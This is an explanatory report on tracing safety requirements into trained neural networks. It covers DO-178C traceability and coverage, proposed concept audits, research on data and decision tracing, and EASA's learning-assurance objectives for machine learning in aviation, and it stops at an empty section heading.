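# Checking What a Neural Network Has Learned Against Its Safety Requirements

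## What traceability demands and what a learned concept is

A concept audit checks the concepts a trained neural network has learned and uses against a list derived from its requirements. A requirement is a written statement of what a system or component must do, against which engineers later check it. A concept is a property people can name, such as "triangular shape" or "ragged border", that the network may represent in its internal calculations. Researchers have proposed such audits because makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices want to use neural networks for jobs like spotting obstacles and reading images of skin. The usual way to show that safety-critical software is fit for use relies on code that a person wrote to meet a requirement, and a neural network has no such code.

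That usual way relies on traceability, a recorded link between two development products, such as a requirement and the code that implements it. Civil aviation has detailed guidance on the practice in DO-178C, a 2011 software document from two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes DO-178C in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as an acceptable means of showing that software meets the airworthiness rules, "but not the only means". In principle, an applicant with a neural network could therefore propose something else.

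### From system requirement to code

Under DO-178C, developers start from the system requirements that apply to the software and write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They then split these into low-level requirements and, at the same step, define a software architecture, which consists of the program's components and the connections between them. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, quote the standard's definition of a low-level requirement as one from which source code "can be directly implemented without further information". They explain that the architecture has to come at the same step because engineers can only divide a requirement into smaller ones after they have divided the function into smaller functions. Programmers write the source code from the low-level requirements and the architecture, and a compiler turns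 it into the executable code that runs on the aircraft.

The software's level determines how much of this chain a developer must document. Levels run from A, the most critical, to E, which carries no objectives, and are based on the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study that reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C, shows that objectives for low-level requirements begin only at Level C. At Level D, a developer must still trace high-level requirements to system requirements and show that the executable code satisfies them, but part of the difficulty does not arise for a network at this level.

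*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Level B system built to detect nearby aircraft and steer a drone away from them. The team refined the system requirements into 16 high-level and 32 low-level requirements. Under the first low-level requirement, the traffic-detection function must fetch the sensor readings whenever the sensor is active. The second gives the valid ranges for those readings. The team then used a commercial tool to link each function in the code to its low-level requirements, and through them to the system requirements.

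The link itself can be very plain. In the example that Aravantinos and Diehl give, it is a comment with the number REQ_123, which an engineer types just above the function that implements that requirement. Suppose REQ_123 reads: "The software shall switch on the low-fuel warning when fuel is below 500 kg and an engine is running." The code might look like this:

```
/* REQ_123 */
void low_fuel_warning(int fuel_kg, bool engine_running) {
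    if (fuel_kg < 500 && engine_running) {
        warning_on();
    }
}
```

Now suppose the same program has a function called `silence_warnings` with no requirement number above it. Suppose also that the code never mentions REQ_124, a requirement about switching the warning off after refuelling. A reviewer who looks for the code behind each requirement will find none for REQ_124, so somebody forgot to write a function. That reviewer will miss `silence_warnings`, because no requirement leads to it. Only a reviewer who goes through the code and looks for the requirement behind each function will find it. It may be a leftover debugging aid that could mute a real warning in flight.

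This is why the links have to be complete in both directions. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) notes that the 2011 revision of the standard made the two directions explicit. NASA has the same rule for its own software. Its handbook entry for the rule, *SWE-052*, recommends a traceability matrix, a table in which each row runs from a requirement through the design to the code and the tests. The entry calls an element with no parent an "orphan". An orphan is not necessarily an error, so the project team discusses each one and adds the missing requirement if the element is necessary. DO-178C also allows "derived" requirements, which specify behaviour beyond anything at the level above, but developers must record why each one exists and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

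A trace is fairly weak evidence by itself. It shows that somebody thought a piece of code met a requirement, and Aravantinos and Diehl describe it as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument. In the drone project, Zrelli and colleagues had already linked every high-level requirement to a system requirement when a formal check found a case in which the system identified a collision threat but made no avoiding manoeuvre. The requirements were too vague. One did not specify when a manoeuvre should start, and another did not specify which threat took priority when there were several.

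### Structural coverage

Under DO-178C, developers also write tests from the requirements. Structural coverage analysis then identifies which parts of the code those tests did not execute. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, stresses that this analysis is a way to judge whether the requirements-based tests were thorough, not a form of testing. It also helps to show that the software has no unintended functions. In the example above, no test written from a requirement would call `silence_warnings`, so the analysis would report it as code that never ran, even if a careless engineer had typed a requirement number above it.

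The required coverage rises with the software level. Level D requires none. Level C requires statement coverage, which means every statement must run at least once. For the low-fuel function, one test with 400 kg of fuel and an engine running is enough. Level B also requires decision coverage, which means every decision must evaluate to both true and false. This adds a test in which the warning stays off, such as one with 800 kg of fuel and an engine running.

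Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, where the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. A third test, with 400 kg and the engines off, completes the set for this function. According to Holloway, the committee behind the standard wanted Level A tests to cover the logic fully, but recognised that this was impractical. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, while modified condition/decision coverage can need as few as 11 tests.

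### Verification and validation

Everything so far concerns verification, which means checking that the product meets its requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones. SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), the companion guidance for whole aircraft and systems, pairs the two as "validation of requirements and verification of the design implementation". If the low-fuel warning comes on at 499 kg, as REQ_123 requires, verification has succeeded. But if the aircraft needs 800 kg to reach another airport, REQ_123 is wrong, and tracing or testing against it will not reveal the error.

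DO-178C leaves most of that second question to a separate safety process. Holloway explains that the standard assumes this process has already produced a complete set of requirements. If it has, correct software is safe, and developers can concentrate on correctness. The assumption matters for neural networks too, because a network that satisfies a poor requirement is no safer than a conventional program that does.

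Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in a different sense. They divide their labelled examples into three sets: a training set to fit the network, a validation set to compare versions and improve the design, and a test set to measure the final version once. An engineer who reports good validation results has measured performance on examples held back from training, but has not examined whether the requirements are right. Aravantinos and Diehl remark that this usage is close to the opposite of the one in safety engineering. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the draft standard for airborne machine learning keeps the aviation meaning of validation but still calls one of the three datasets the "validation" dataset.

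### Where a neural network breaks the chain

A neural network does contain ordinary code. Programmers write the loops that multiply and add numbers, and they can trace those loops to a requirement to multiply and add. But the same loops could serve a pedestrian detector or a skin-lesion classifier, depending on the numbers loaded into them. These numbers are the weights. A training program sets them by running the network on labelled examples, measuring the error and shifting each weight slightly so as to reduce it, over and over. The behaviour that the requirement describes depends on the weights, and nobody writes low-level requirements for them. (Aravantinos and Diehl argue that for the tasks where networks are worth using, nobody could.)

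*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that neural networks break traceability partly because no requirements document specifies their weights. An engineer can rerun a frozen network, one that has stopped learning, a thousand times and get the same answer each time, and still have no record of why any weight has the value it has. The paper puts much of the blame on a lack of determinism, which is a weaker argument. It says that traceability assumes the same input always gives the same output, and that a network trained on data does not satisfy this. That seems mistaken for the networks that aviation is considering first, which are frozen before they enter service. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the outputs of such models are neither random nor unpredictable.

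Structural coverage fails even more completely. A conventional program takes different branches for different inputs, so code that the tests never execute can reveal unintended functions, but a typical network performs nearly the same arithmetic on every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can therefore give 100% coverage, which makes the measure useless for finding unintended functions.

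The top and bottom of the traceability chain remain, since developers can still write high-level requirements and test the finished network against them. The tests measure how often the network is right on the test examples, but not what it relies on. If every pedestrian in the test images stands near a zebra crossing, a network that has learned to look for stripes on the road may score very well. Regulators have begun to write separate guidance for trained models, much of it about the data and the training process. Concept audits are an attempt to recover some of the missing middle of the chain from the network itself.

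### Neurons, directions and embeddings

A neuron is a small calculation. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function replaces negative values with zero, which gives

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the constant. The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that input. Networks arrange neurons in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. In an image classifier the first layer receives the pixels and the last produces a score for each possible answer.

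The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space gives each neuron a fixed weight, and the reading along the direction is the weighted sum of the activations. For example, if a layer of three neurons has activations (2, 0, 1), the reading along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Directions matter because concepts often do not correspond to single neurons. A concept may be spread over many neurons, each of which may also respond to several unrelated things. In a concept audit, a component is any part of the network to which the auditor may assign a concept, such as a neuron or a direction.

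An embedding is a list of numbers that a network produces to represent a whole image or piece of text. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and another for text. Its developers trained the two together on captioned images so that an image and its caption end up close together in a shared space. This lets people compare an unlabelled photograph of a mole with the phrase "a mole with a ragged border".

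The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the result is 24/25, or 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, it is 0. A score means little by itself, so an auditor would normally compare the score for "ragged border" with the score for "smooth border" on the same image. CLIP is also a trained network with weights that nobody has traced, so an audit that relies on it inherits its mistakes.

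### The four links of a concept audit

To provide traceability, a concept audit needs four links: from requirement to concept list, from concept to component, from component to decision, and from every component that matters back to a requirement. For example, a detector might have the requirement "The function shall detect pedestrians anywhere on the road."

People have to use their judgement to link the requirement to a list of concepts. They might list heads, legs and wheelchairs as things the detector ought to represent. They should also list spurious concepts, which correlate with the right answer in the data but should not influence the decision. The zebra crossing is a spurious concept because the requirement covers the whole road. The list takes roughly the place of low-level requirements, but it is much looser. A programmer can write code from a low-level requirement alone, but nobody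 could build a pedestrian detector from the words "head" and "legs". The list also needs validation in the aviation sense, because if the experts who write it forget wheelchairs, even a perfect audit against it will not reveal the omission.

The auditor next has to link each concept to a component by finding where it is in the network. The evidence might be a direction whose reading is high for images with heads and low for images without them. If a search for "wheelchair" finds nothing, that resembles the untraced REQ_124 and suggests that the network never learned something it needs. This is weaker evidence than a failed text search for REQ_124 in ordinary software, because a search for a concept can miss one that is there if the method is poor or the example images are badly chosen.

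In ordinary software, a programmer can read the link from component to decision in the code, for instance that the result of the fuel warning function switches on the light. In a neural network, a direction may track heads very accurately while the final answer hardly depends on it, so correlation between a component and a concept does not show that the component affects the decision. To test this, the auditor has to intervene, for instance by setting the reading along the "head" direction to zero, leaving everything else alone, and measuring how much the detector's score changes. Even then, a small change is ambiguous, because another part of the network may carry the same information.

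To trace in the other direction, back to a requirement, the auditor starts from the components that influence the decision and asks what each one represents. This is the direction that would expose the equivalent of `silence_warnings`. If a component represents a head, it traces to the requirement, but a component that represents a zebra crossing is a defect. A component that matches no concept on the list, valid or spurious, represents an unexpected concept, the network's version of an orphan. The team could treat it as NASA's engineers treat orphans, by either justifying it with a new requirement or removing it.

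This backward link is probably the hardest of the four to complete. A reviewer can go through a program's finite list of functions one by one. But even a layer of 1,000 neurons has infinitely many directions, so the auditor must first choose which components to examine and then show that the rest have little effect on the decision.

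## The first proposals: trace neurons to features, or trace data and decisions

In 2017, Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán asked where a trace from a requirement should end when a neural network implements it. Their short paper appeared in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), the proceedings of a research workshop. Their example was a self-driving car that has to stop for crossing pedestrians. They asked whether the requirement must be linked to particular parts of the network, or whether the manufacturer could link it to training examples instead, such as a million images of people crossing the road. They also named a third possible end point, a "safety cage" of conventional safeguards around the network, and left the choice to future research.

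A 2017 paper from fortiss, a research institute in Munich, proposed tracing requirements to neurons. A 2018 paper from the same institute instead proposed tracing them to data and to the engineers' decisions. Frederik Diehl co-wrote both.

### Neurons and formal proofs

In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) started from three requirements in existing software standards: people can understand the implementation, it is correct, and its specification is the right one. Developers normally support the first by tracing the specification to the code. For a neural network, Cheng and colleagues proposed linking individual neurons to features, meaning the conditions under which each neuron activates. To show correctness, they proposed replacing modified condition/decision coverage with formal analysis, which uses mathematical proof instead of tests.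 They also proposed treating the training data as a new kind of specification that developers must check. For a driving network, this means checking that the data contains no examples of risky driving.

Their objection to the coverage measure depends on the function that each neuron applies to its sum. If the function is the inverse tangent, a smooth curve, the neuron has no if-then-else branch, so a single test gives full coverage. A ReLU neuron, which computes max(0, z), branches on whether its sum z is positive. The number of possible patterns of active and inactive neurons doubles with each such neuron, so a network of 40 has 2⁴⁰ patterns, about a trillion. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the measure is intractable for ReLU networks.

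That conclusion seems too strong, because modified condition/decision coverage does not require testing every pattern. Each ReLU branch has only one condition, so the tests only need to make each neuron active at least once and inactive at least once, and a fairly small set of inputs might do that. The better objection is that nobody wrote the branch for a purpose, so seeing it go both ways does not help a reviewer decide whether the neuron does something unintended.

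The team tried formal analysis on a network that predicts motion for a self-driving car on a highway. The network's 84 inputs describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. Its output is a probability distribution over possible actions, each with a sideways velocity and a forward acceleration. The safety requirement was that the network must never suggest a large velocity to the left when there is a vehicle on the left. Specifically, the mean of the distribution had to stay within a threshold.

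To check this for all inputs at once, they translated the network into constraints for a mathematical solver. In the usual translation, a ReLU neuron with sum z and activation a becomes

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ M·d, a ≤ z + M·(1 − d),

where d is either 0 or 1 and M is a number larger than z can ever be in size. When d is 1, the constraints force a to equal z, and when d is 0 they force a to be zero, which reproduces the branch exactly. The solver then looks for the largest leftward velocity that the network could ever suggest with a vehicle on the left. The table gives the results for networks of different sizes, apparently with four layers of 10 to 60 neurons each.

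| Network | Largest lateral velocity with a vehicle on the left | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5.4 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | No maximum found before the time limit; proved never above 3 m/s | 3.1 hours for the proof |

Cheng and colleagues had trained the networks on the same data and were surprised that not all of them could guarantee the safety property. They do not state the threshold, so readers cannot tell which networks failed. When a network passes, this kind of proof is much stronger evidence than a test result because it also covers situations that nobody thought to test.

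But these networks were tiny, and checking the largest took hours on a 12-core machine. The requirement was also unusually easy to write down, since the inputs include the position of the vehicle on the left. A camera-based detector receives only pixels, and nobody knows how to write "there is a pedestrian on the road" as a formula over pixels.

The attempt to link neurons to features got much less far. The paper does not match a single neuron in the motion predictor to a feature. Cheng and colleagues conceded that available techniques could only partly achieve this kind of understanding. They gave the example of deconvolution, which projects a neuron's activation back onto the input image to show what set it off. (Researchers later extracted rules that link neurons to features from an aircraft taxiing network.)

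### The argument against low-level requirements

Aravantinos and Diehl thought that tracing to neurons was futile, at least for the time being. They wrote that it was impossible to interpret the role of a particular neuron, so a reviewer who followed a trace to one would not understand what it did.

They also argued that low-level requirements cannot exist for the functions that need a network. If engineers could refine "detect pedestrians" into low-level requirements, programmers could write the code from those requirements, and nobody would need a network. Engineers use networks for computer vision because decades of attempts to break the problem down by hand gave worse results.

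This argument is about the function, not about networks in general, and it has exceptions. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace system that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Its compact network replaces an algorithm that needed a lot of computing, so people already knew how to program the function. The argument also applies only to requirements detailed enough to code from, so it does not rule out the looser list of concepts that an audit needs.

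Aravantinos and Diehl replaced low-level requirements and a software architecture with what the machine-learning software needs to produce the network. This consists of the training data, the layout of the layers and the "learning configuration", which includes the measure of error, the random seeds and the software and hardware versions. They then had to find something for each of these to trace to.

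### Tracing data and decisions

Linking each image in a dataset directly to a requirement does not justify including any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl give the example of the requirement "The function shall recognize obstacles in urban context". Every image in the dataset will be urban, so every image traces to the same sentence. They propose using a "domain coverage model", a document that divides the domain into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image traces to a part, and each part traces to the requirement.

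The model can be checked in both directions, like a traceability matrix. A part with no images is a gap in the data, and an image that fits no part suggests that either the image does not belong or the model is incomplete. Writing the model can also expose vague requirements, such as whether a highway inside the city limits counts as urban. A part is probably too broad if a very large number of images trace to it, and too narrow if hardly any do. Aravantinos and Diehl do not say how many is too many. They accept that engineers may have to adjust the model after seeing the data, which is unusual for a requirement.

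They proposed tracing decisions for the layout and the learning configuration. Engineers arrive at these by trial and error, so they can justify a version only by showing that it did better than the one before. Each new version would therefore link to the previous version and to its score on a single agreed metric. The metric should reflect the network's function. For instance, it might allow a car to be mistaken for a pedestrian but not the reverse. If the team changes the metric partway through the project, it has to recheck the whole chain of versions.

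Aravantinos and Diehl admit that developers can get around this scheme. A developer can deliver only the last version and claim that it was, by luck, the first attempt. They consider requiring every project to start from a catalogue of approved simple networks, but the developer could still leave out everything between the first version and the last. They also consider limiting each step, for example to one added layer, but this might be too strict because some networks only become good after several layers are added.

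The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected the paper, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the anonymous reviews with it. One reviewer liked the idea of tracing versions to their scores, but objected that the domain coverage model "does not give any confidence" that the trained network will meet its high-level requirements. Keeping an honest record would not solve this larger problem.

The highway networks from the year before support the reviewer's point. Cheng and colleagues had checked that the training data contained no dangerous moves to the left, and all the networks learned from that data. Any trace from the requirement to the data would have been the same for every network, yet the largest leftward velocity was more than four times as high in one network as in another. The version scores do not solve this problem either, because a pedestrian detector that relies on zebra crossings can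 raise its score at each step by getting better at finding stripes. A good domain coverage model might reveal that the dataset has no pedestrians away from crossings, but only if somebody thought to include them as a separate part.

### Making the record repeatable

Later work made these records much more reliable. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, describe a system that the company Xwing built to link requirements, data, training and test results. Their example is a network that spots other aircraft in camera images. They judged that formal verification did not yet scale to the large networks used for vision, and that a requirement such as good performance in any weather is hard or impossible to state formally.

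Only five things determine what the network outputs: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the finished network, and the image it receives. The first four are fixed before flight, so Xwing records them all. Stored images never change. Labels and datasets can change, but each version has a digital fingerprint, so engineers can reconstruct any dataset they have used. When training starts, the system also records the versions of the code, libraries, graphics processors and drivers. With random variation switched off, anyone with the record can train the network again and get the same file, byte for byte.

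This partly solves the problem of the dishonest developer. A regulator could repeat the training and confirm that the stated data and code produce the delivered network, but would not learn about failed attempts that the developer never recorded.

Gariel and colleagues also want a separate certification dataset for testing, from different flights and preferably from an independent party. It should cover the whole operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. Labels such as time of day and distance let engineers break down the results by condition.

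In a trial with 724 training images and 379 test images, the network reached an average precision of 79%, a score that combines missed aircraft and false alarms. It did better on aircraft within 375 metres than on those more than a kilometre away. Breaking results down by distance is useful because an overall score doesn't show this difference, but such breakdowns only cover conditions that somebody chose to label. Gariel and colleagues did not intend the network for certification, and they did not test whether small changes to an image could disrupt its output.

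Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, took the data links further for a system that reads airport signs through a camera on the aircraft. They wrote data requirements that named three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and several ranges of distance and camera position. They then tagged each image with the requirements it served and generated a traceability matrix. For a set of 552 images, the matrix lists 228 in fair weather, 108 in rain, 96 in fog and 48 in snow. These add up to 480, so 72 images seem to have no weather tag, a gap that a traceability matrix should expose.

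Dmitriev and colleagues wanted to meet the DO-178C objectives for Level C software, which include low-level requirements. They counted the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. But developers must also identify any derived requirements, and the team found this practically infeasible for a network.

They relied on redundancy instead. Two networks of different designs, trained on images from different flight simulators, process the same scene, and a monitor blocks the output if their results disagree. The team justified five of the 23 objectives in the analysis this way. The arrangement is similar to the safety cage of Borg, Englund and Durán. Redundancy should catch many errors that only one network makes, but both sets of images follow the same written data requirements, so both networks could make the same mistake if those requirements omit something.

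### Data-level tracing in 2025 and 2026

Mainstream safety engineering now has methods that closely resemble the domain coverage model. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, maps each safety requirement and each aspect of the operational design domain to requirements on the dataset. It also uses established hazard-analysis methods to look for anything these requirements miss. In one method, engineers apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each item, and "no" might lead them to notice that the data has no pedestrians at night. This is more systematic than relying on someone to remember such cases, but it still depends on expert judgement.

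*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) extends the record down to single training examples. Its system, FG-Trac, logs when and how a training program uses each example. It combines the log entries into one short code and stores it on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. If anyone later alters an entry, the log no longer matches the code.

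FG-Trac also estimates how much each training example s influenced the network's answer on another example t:

I(s → t) = Σ_c ∇ℓ(θ_c, t) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, s).

Here θ_c stands for the weights at a saved point c during training, and ∇ℓ lists how the error on an example changes as each weight changes. If the lists for s and t point in similar directions, the score is positive, and a training step that reduces the error on s also tends to reduce it on t.

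In a test with 60,000 small photographs, one picture of a deer had scores of about 9 to 12 for other deer and about −1.6 for frogs, cats and horses. The logging added less than 2% to the training time and barely changed the accuracy. With two sets of brain scans and a more complex network, logging made training take 2.5 and 2.9 times as long.

These scores link an answer to data, which neither of the fortiss papers managed to do in practice, but they do not identify the feature the examples share. A deer picture may help the network recognise other deer because of the antlers or the grass in the background, and the score would be high in both cases. The earlier loophole also remains, since Chen and colleagues say that FG-Trac does not deal with operators who bypass or suppress the logging before the code goes onto the blockchain.

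Tracing is also harder because developers now often build on networks that other people trained. Xwing's aircraft detector, for example, started from weights already trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that the usual documents, such as model cards and dataset cards, each describe one item but do not connect it to the items it came from. The paper proposes signed statements about a model's origins that other software can check without seeing trade secrets. Aravantinos and Diehl had already warned in 2018 that a full version history might reveal a supplier's production secrets.

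In aviation, the committee behind the draft standard for machine learning has accepted that the middle of the chain is missing. Its slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), describe the low-level design that a machine develops as "not directly traceable to functional needs". To address this, the draft sets out processes for managing data, training the model and verifying the result. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes how developers build a model rather than evaluating the model they deploy, a concern similar to the SAFECOMP reviewer's.

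## What aviation certification guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has described what it expects of a trained model in much more detail than the FAA has. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) lists numbered objectives for each stage of development. A Level 1 system assists a person, for instance by pointing out other aircraft to a pilot. A Level 2 system makes some decisions or takes some actions itself while a person oversees it.

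The concept paper has no legal force, but EASA can apply its objectives to an individual project through a document called a certification review item. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has done this with the first applications from several manufacturers. For now, EASA accepts only networks that finish learning before they enter service, and it excludes components at the two most critical levels, A and B. Manufacturers also can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

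### From concept paper to regulation

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, partly in response to the EU AI Act. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the mandate for this work, names Issue 02 of the concept paper as its basis, so the objectives in Issue 02 are probably a good guide to what the final rules will require.

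Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article, quotes EASA's account of the proposal. Developers would have to define the conditions in which each system operates, show that their data represents those conditions, and keep the data traceable. They would also have to monitor the system in service and keep records for investigators. EASA mentions explanations only for operators, who need to understand the system's limits and intervene when necessary. In this account, EASA applies traceability to data and records but does not mention tracing a requirement to anything inside the model.

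The public could comment until March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal, which will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation, had not appeared by then either. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace) had reported that EASA planned it for 2026.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, where there may be no person involved. It also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules.

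### The W-shaped process

Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned activities that justify confidence in a trained model. It has to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements. The model must also perform well on inputs it has not seen before (generalisation) and continue to perform well in adverse conditions (robustness).

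Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with the steps from requirements through design to code running down the left side and tests at each level running up the right. Learning assurance extends the V into a W. The W comes from a 2019–2020 project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in the W and reports on a second project, which worked out the later steps using a system that spots other aircraft through a camera.

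For a system like that, the team first writes requirements for the network. It then collects and labels images that match the requirements, and divides them into training, validation and test sets. Next, it decides which types of network to try and how to measure error, and trains versions until one does well enough on the validation set. This is the bottom of the first V. On the way up, the team measures the chosen version on the test set. EASA warns that a team that changes the network after a poor result may need a new test set, because the old one may no longer be independent.

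The second V begins with a network that works on the developers' computers. Engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware, which may involve storing the weights less precisely. They then repeat the tests to check that the conversion has not changed the results. Finally, they connect the network to the camera and other equipment, check that they used the data correctly throughout, and verify that the system meets the original requirements.

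### Objectives for requirements and data

In the concept paper, DA objectives cover requirements and DM objectives cover data. Under DA-02, the applicant captures the safety, security, functional and operational requirements for the network. Under DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the network's operational design domain and must "trace them to the corresponding parameters" of the wider system. The two sets of parameters can differ. For example, the aircraft may be able to fly in worse weather than the network can handle. This tracing does provide traceability, but it links one written description to another.

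DA-04 calls for data quality requirements, including traceability from the data's origin through every processing step, and DM-07 requires the applicant to verify the data against those requirements. EASA also lists "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods it expects to accept. One of these, DM-07-4, calls for "unambiguous traceability from the data sets to the source data" and for every operation on the data to be reproducible. Xwing's records already seem to provide most of this.

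Showing that the data is complete is much harder. DM-07-1 suggests dividing the operating conditions into boxes and counting the examples in each, much as Aravantinos and Diehl proposed with their domain coverage model. Five parameters with ten ranges each give 100,000 boxes, but ten such parameters give ten billion, nearly all of which would be empty. Some conditions do not fit into boxes at all. EASA concedes that it is "impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images", and a spurious concept such as a zebra crossing would be in the background. EASA expects that judging completeness will, in most cases, need extensive work by experts.

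DA-08 and DA-09 require the applicant to validate derived requirements and pass them to the safety assessment. DO-178C has a similar rule, which Dmitriev and colleagues found infeasible for a network. EASA counts as derived only the requirements that engineers write while they prepare the data, set up the training or implement the model. If a network learns to look for stripes on the road, nobody has written a requirement, so these objectives do not apply.

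### Objectives for training and verification

The LM objectives cover learning, and the IMP objectives cover implementation. LM-04 requires the applicant to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse the network could do in service than in development. The concept paper gives a classic example from statistical learning theory:

G < √( (d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n )

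Here G is the gap between the error rate on the training data and the error rate in service, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a type of network is, meaning how large a set of examples it could fit however they were labelled.

Suppose d is a million and the developer has a million training images. With δ at 1%, the bound is 0.83, which is useless because it allows the error rate in service to be up to 83 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks "without an unreasonable amount of training data".

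Applicants can instead bound the error rate by using a large test set, whatever the size of the network. By a standard result in statistics, about 26,500 independent test images are enough to measure the error rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, but that is a coarse measure for safety. To show with the same confidence that a network fails on fewer than one image in 100,000, an applicant would need about 460,000 images with no failures. These calculations assume that the test images are a random sample of the images the network will receive in service. Successive frames from one flight would not count as independent.

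LM-13 covers robustness. Beyond a random sample, EASA expects tests in conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs from outside the operational design domain, and on "adversarial" cases, which it defines as cases "that are not based on the requirements" but could still affect the network's behaviour. EASA considers formal methods promising here, but notes that current ones seem limited to local evaluations, such as showing that small changes to one image do not change the network's answer.

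The table shows what kind of evidence the main objectives call for.

| Objective | What the applicant must do | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| DA-02, DA-03 | Capture requirements and define the operational design domain | Written requirements |
| DA-04, DM-07 | Set data quality requirements and verify the data against them | Data |
| DA-08, DA-09 | Pass derived requirements to the safety assessment and validate them | Written requirements |
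| LM-01, LM-15 | Describe the model's architecture and the final model | The model's structure, without what its parts represent |
| LM-02 | Set requirements for training, including "explainability capabilities of the selected model" | Written requirements, which could concern the inside of the model |
| LM-04, LM-14 | Provide generalisation bounds and check them on the test set | Data and behaviour |
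| LM-09, LM-10 | Measure performance and verify behaviour against requirements | Behaviour |
| LM-11 | Analyse whether training gives stable results when the data or starting weights change | The training process |
| LM-12, LM-13 | Verify stability and robustness | Behaviour |
| IMP-06 | Show that conversion has preserved the model's defined properties | Whatever properties the applicant has defined |

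Only LM-01 and LM-15 necessarily require information about the network's internals, and a developer could satisfy both with a diagram of the layers and a file of weights. LM-02 could require more, but the applicant decides what its explainability requirements contain.

### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

The concept paper discusses explainability in two places. "Development and post-ops" explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who have time to study the system. Operational explainability is for pilots and air traffic controllers. An engineer could spend weeks studying a map of 1,000 directions inside the network and find a defect, but the map would not help a pilot who has to decide quickly whether to accept a new altitude the system recommends.

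A concept audit is mainly for engineers and certifiers. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants' options include choosing a more interpretable type of network, extracting rules from a network, and using heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the answer. A heatmap does not name a concept, so if it highlights a pedestrian's feet and the road beneath them, the engineer still has to work out whether the network responded to the shoes or the stripes on the road.

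Cima and colleagues surveyed explanation methods and asked which gaps in learning assurance those methods might fill. But EASA does not require a full account of a network's reasoning for approval. Where that is out of reach, Bezzecchi and colleagues say, EASA expects additional safety measures to cover the remaining risk. This concession is sensible, since nobody can yet fully explain the reasoning of a large vision network. It also means a manufacturer could probably gain approval without identifying any concepts inside its network.

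### How the joint standard replaces low-level requirements

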